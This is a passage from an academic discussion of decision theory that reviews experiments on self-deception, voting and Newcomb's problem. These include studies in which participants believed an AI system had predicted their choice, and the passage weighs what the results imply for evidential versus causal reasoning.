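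The account of Fernbach and colleagues also predicts that people can misread their own acts only if the situation leaves some doubt about what they are doing on purpose, so the effect should disappear when there is no such doubt. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments in which people tracked a dot, and concluded that self-deception depends on such vagueness.

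Researchers disagree about how deliberate this behavior is. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues against modelling self-deception on one person deceiving another, and says this model has guided Quattrone and Tversky, among others. If he is right, the students need not have had a hidden plan, because wanting a healthy heart could have biased their judgment of when the cold became unbearable.

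In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, students imagined an election and read one of two theories about which voters would decide it. Under the first theory, the result depended on how many of each party's supporters turned out, so a student's decision to vote was a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Under the second, the student's decision was no such sign. A single vote had the same effect under both theories, but students who read the first were more likely to say they would vote.

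Here nobody could hide the choice from themselves, so self-deception is a poor explanation. Some students may have reasoned as EDT recommends, and others may have had a vague sense that their voting would cause others to vote. The first theory may also have reminded students of a duty. Someone who learns that her side will win only if its supporters turn out may think it unfair to leave the voting to the others. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that CDT recommends against voting in a large election only on assumptions that rule out most people's actual motives. Those motives also make it hard to infer from someone's intention to vote which decision theory they follow.

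### What people do with Newcomb's boxes

Newcomb's problem removes most of these motives, since only the agent's own money is at stake. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 31% of philosophers favoured taking one box and 40% favoured taking both. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the problem or held another view.

Other people's answers vary widely. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) review three earlier sets of answers and add two new sets in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*.

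| Source of the answers | People | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Greene, Latham and colleagues, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| Greene, Latham and colleagues, second experiment | 92 | 34% |

In both of the new experiments, a game-show host offers the participant $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong has already put a million dollars in the participant's bank account if it predicted they would refuse. Refusing corresponds to taking one box.

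The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. It included a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information it collected before the show. Its check that participants understood the rules covered all four combinations of choice and prediction, while the first experiment's check covered only the two in which the machine is right. Its participants were recruited through a different website.

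Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked, and most of their participants still chose one box, so Greene, Latham and colleagues think the questions mattered most. They suggest that people tacitly assume that two things that always go together must be causally connected, and that thinking about what would happen if the machine were wrong makes people realise their choice can't affect whether the money is there.

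That is plausible, but three things changed at once, so the experiments can't show which one was responsible. Both also excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the answers come from an unusually careful minority.

Even a slight suspicion of causal influence can justify taking one box under CDT. If the agent's choice somehow determines whether the million is there, taking one box is better by $999,000; otherwise, taking both is better by $1,000. She should therefore take one box if her probability that her choice has this influence is above 0.001. Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that anyone facing the problem ought to have some small suspicion of this influence, so an inclination towards one box need not come from evidential reasoning. He adds that people don't have the same inclination in medical cases like Susan's, which have the same structure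 but where nobody imagines that smoking could change a gene.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used smaller prizes, paid in real money, with $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. The threshold for c is then one third, so a slight suspicion is not enough. In their first study, 41 of 100 people took one box when they believed that an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second study, with 601 people, 42% to 45% took one box with the AI and 15% with a random device.

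People who took one box in the random conditions gave up a dollar without a reason under either theory, so some of the one-boxing with the AI probably also came from carelessness or misunderstanding. The AI still made a large difference, which Naito and Shirado attribute to a shift from causal to evidential reasoning.

Participants' reported beliefs fit this explanation only in part. If the predictor is right with probability r, the conditional expected values in dollars are 3r for taking one box and 1 + 3(1 − r) for taking both, so one box is better only if r is above two thirds. In the second study, people thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which makes one box worth $1.86 and both boxes worth $2.14. EDT would therefore recommend both boxes to someone with the average belief. Some people must have given a higher estimate, but the estimates of those who took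 one box were not significantly higher than the estimates of those who took both.

Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how confident they are that they will act as they anticipate, and that this determines whether they connect their choice with the prediction. Their model mixing evidential and causal reasoning fitted the choices best, though only slightly better than the purely evidential model. The mixed model scored 713, the purely evidential model 716 and the purely causal model 729, where lower is better.

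Participants gave different reasons for taking one box. One had realised that, if the AI was accurate, committing to one box was the only way to get the most money. Others were trying to outwit the AI. They expected it to predict that they would play safe and take both boxes, so they took only one. But if the AI had predicted that, the box they took would be empty. These participants misunderstood the payoffs, and neither theory would recommend taking one box given what they expected.

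In a third study, 303 people considered more ordinary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere. You must then decide whether to turn down an interview with another firm. Across three such stories, people made the choice corresponding to one box 27% of the time when an AI made the prediction, 37% when a human expert did and 11% when nobody did. One participant declined the interview so as not to "jeopardize" the offer, although the story said that nothing could now affect it. This person seems to have been reasoning about causes, but mistakenly.

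On this evidence, confusion about causes seems to be one important source of one-boxing, though some of it may come from real evidential reasoning. Self-deception probably matters more in tasks like the cold-water one, where people can be unsure how far they control what they are doing.

### From what people choose to what they should choose

Based on their second experiment, Greene, Latham and colleagues reject the claim that most people take one box. Someone might use that claim to argue that people commonly have an evidential intuition, which a theory of rational choice should respect. The same experiment also gives little support to causal decision theorists who hope that ordinary people share their reasoning.

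Greene, Latham and colleagues asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning unable to remember whether they had taken or refused the $1,000, and to say which they would prefer to learn. A causal decision theorist should hope to learn that she refused it, since she would then almost certainly have a million dollars in the bank. Of the 61 people who had taken the money, only five preferred to learn that they had refused it. The researchers conclude that these people do not distinguish between good news and a good choice. However, some participants may have thought they were being asked whether they stood by their decision.

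People's earnings don't settle the matter either. Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on the AI's supposed prediction. But the AI made no real predictions, so taking one box always cost exactly a dollar. With an accurate predictor, one-boxers would have earned more than two-boxers, but the dispute about why two-boxers end up poorer would remain.

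Surveys are more directly relevant to arguments that rely on what everyone supposedly thinks. Egan appealed to such agreement in the case of Paul's button, and Ahmed did so in the case of Suzie's bets, but both relied on informal reports about particular wordings. The share of people taking one box fell from 85% to 34% after a few changes to the wording and the questions, so it is worth checking whether the verdicts on Paul and Suzie are more stable.
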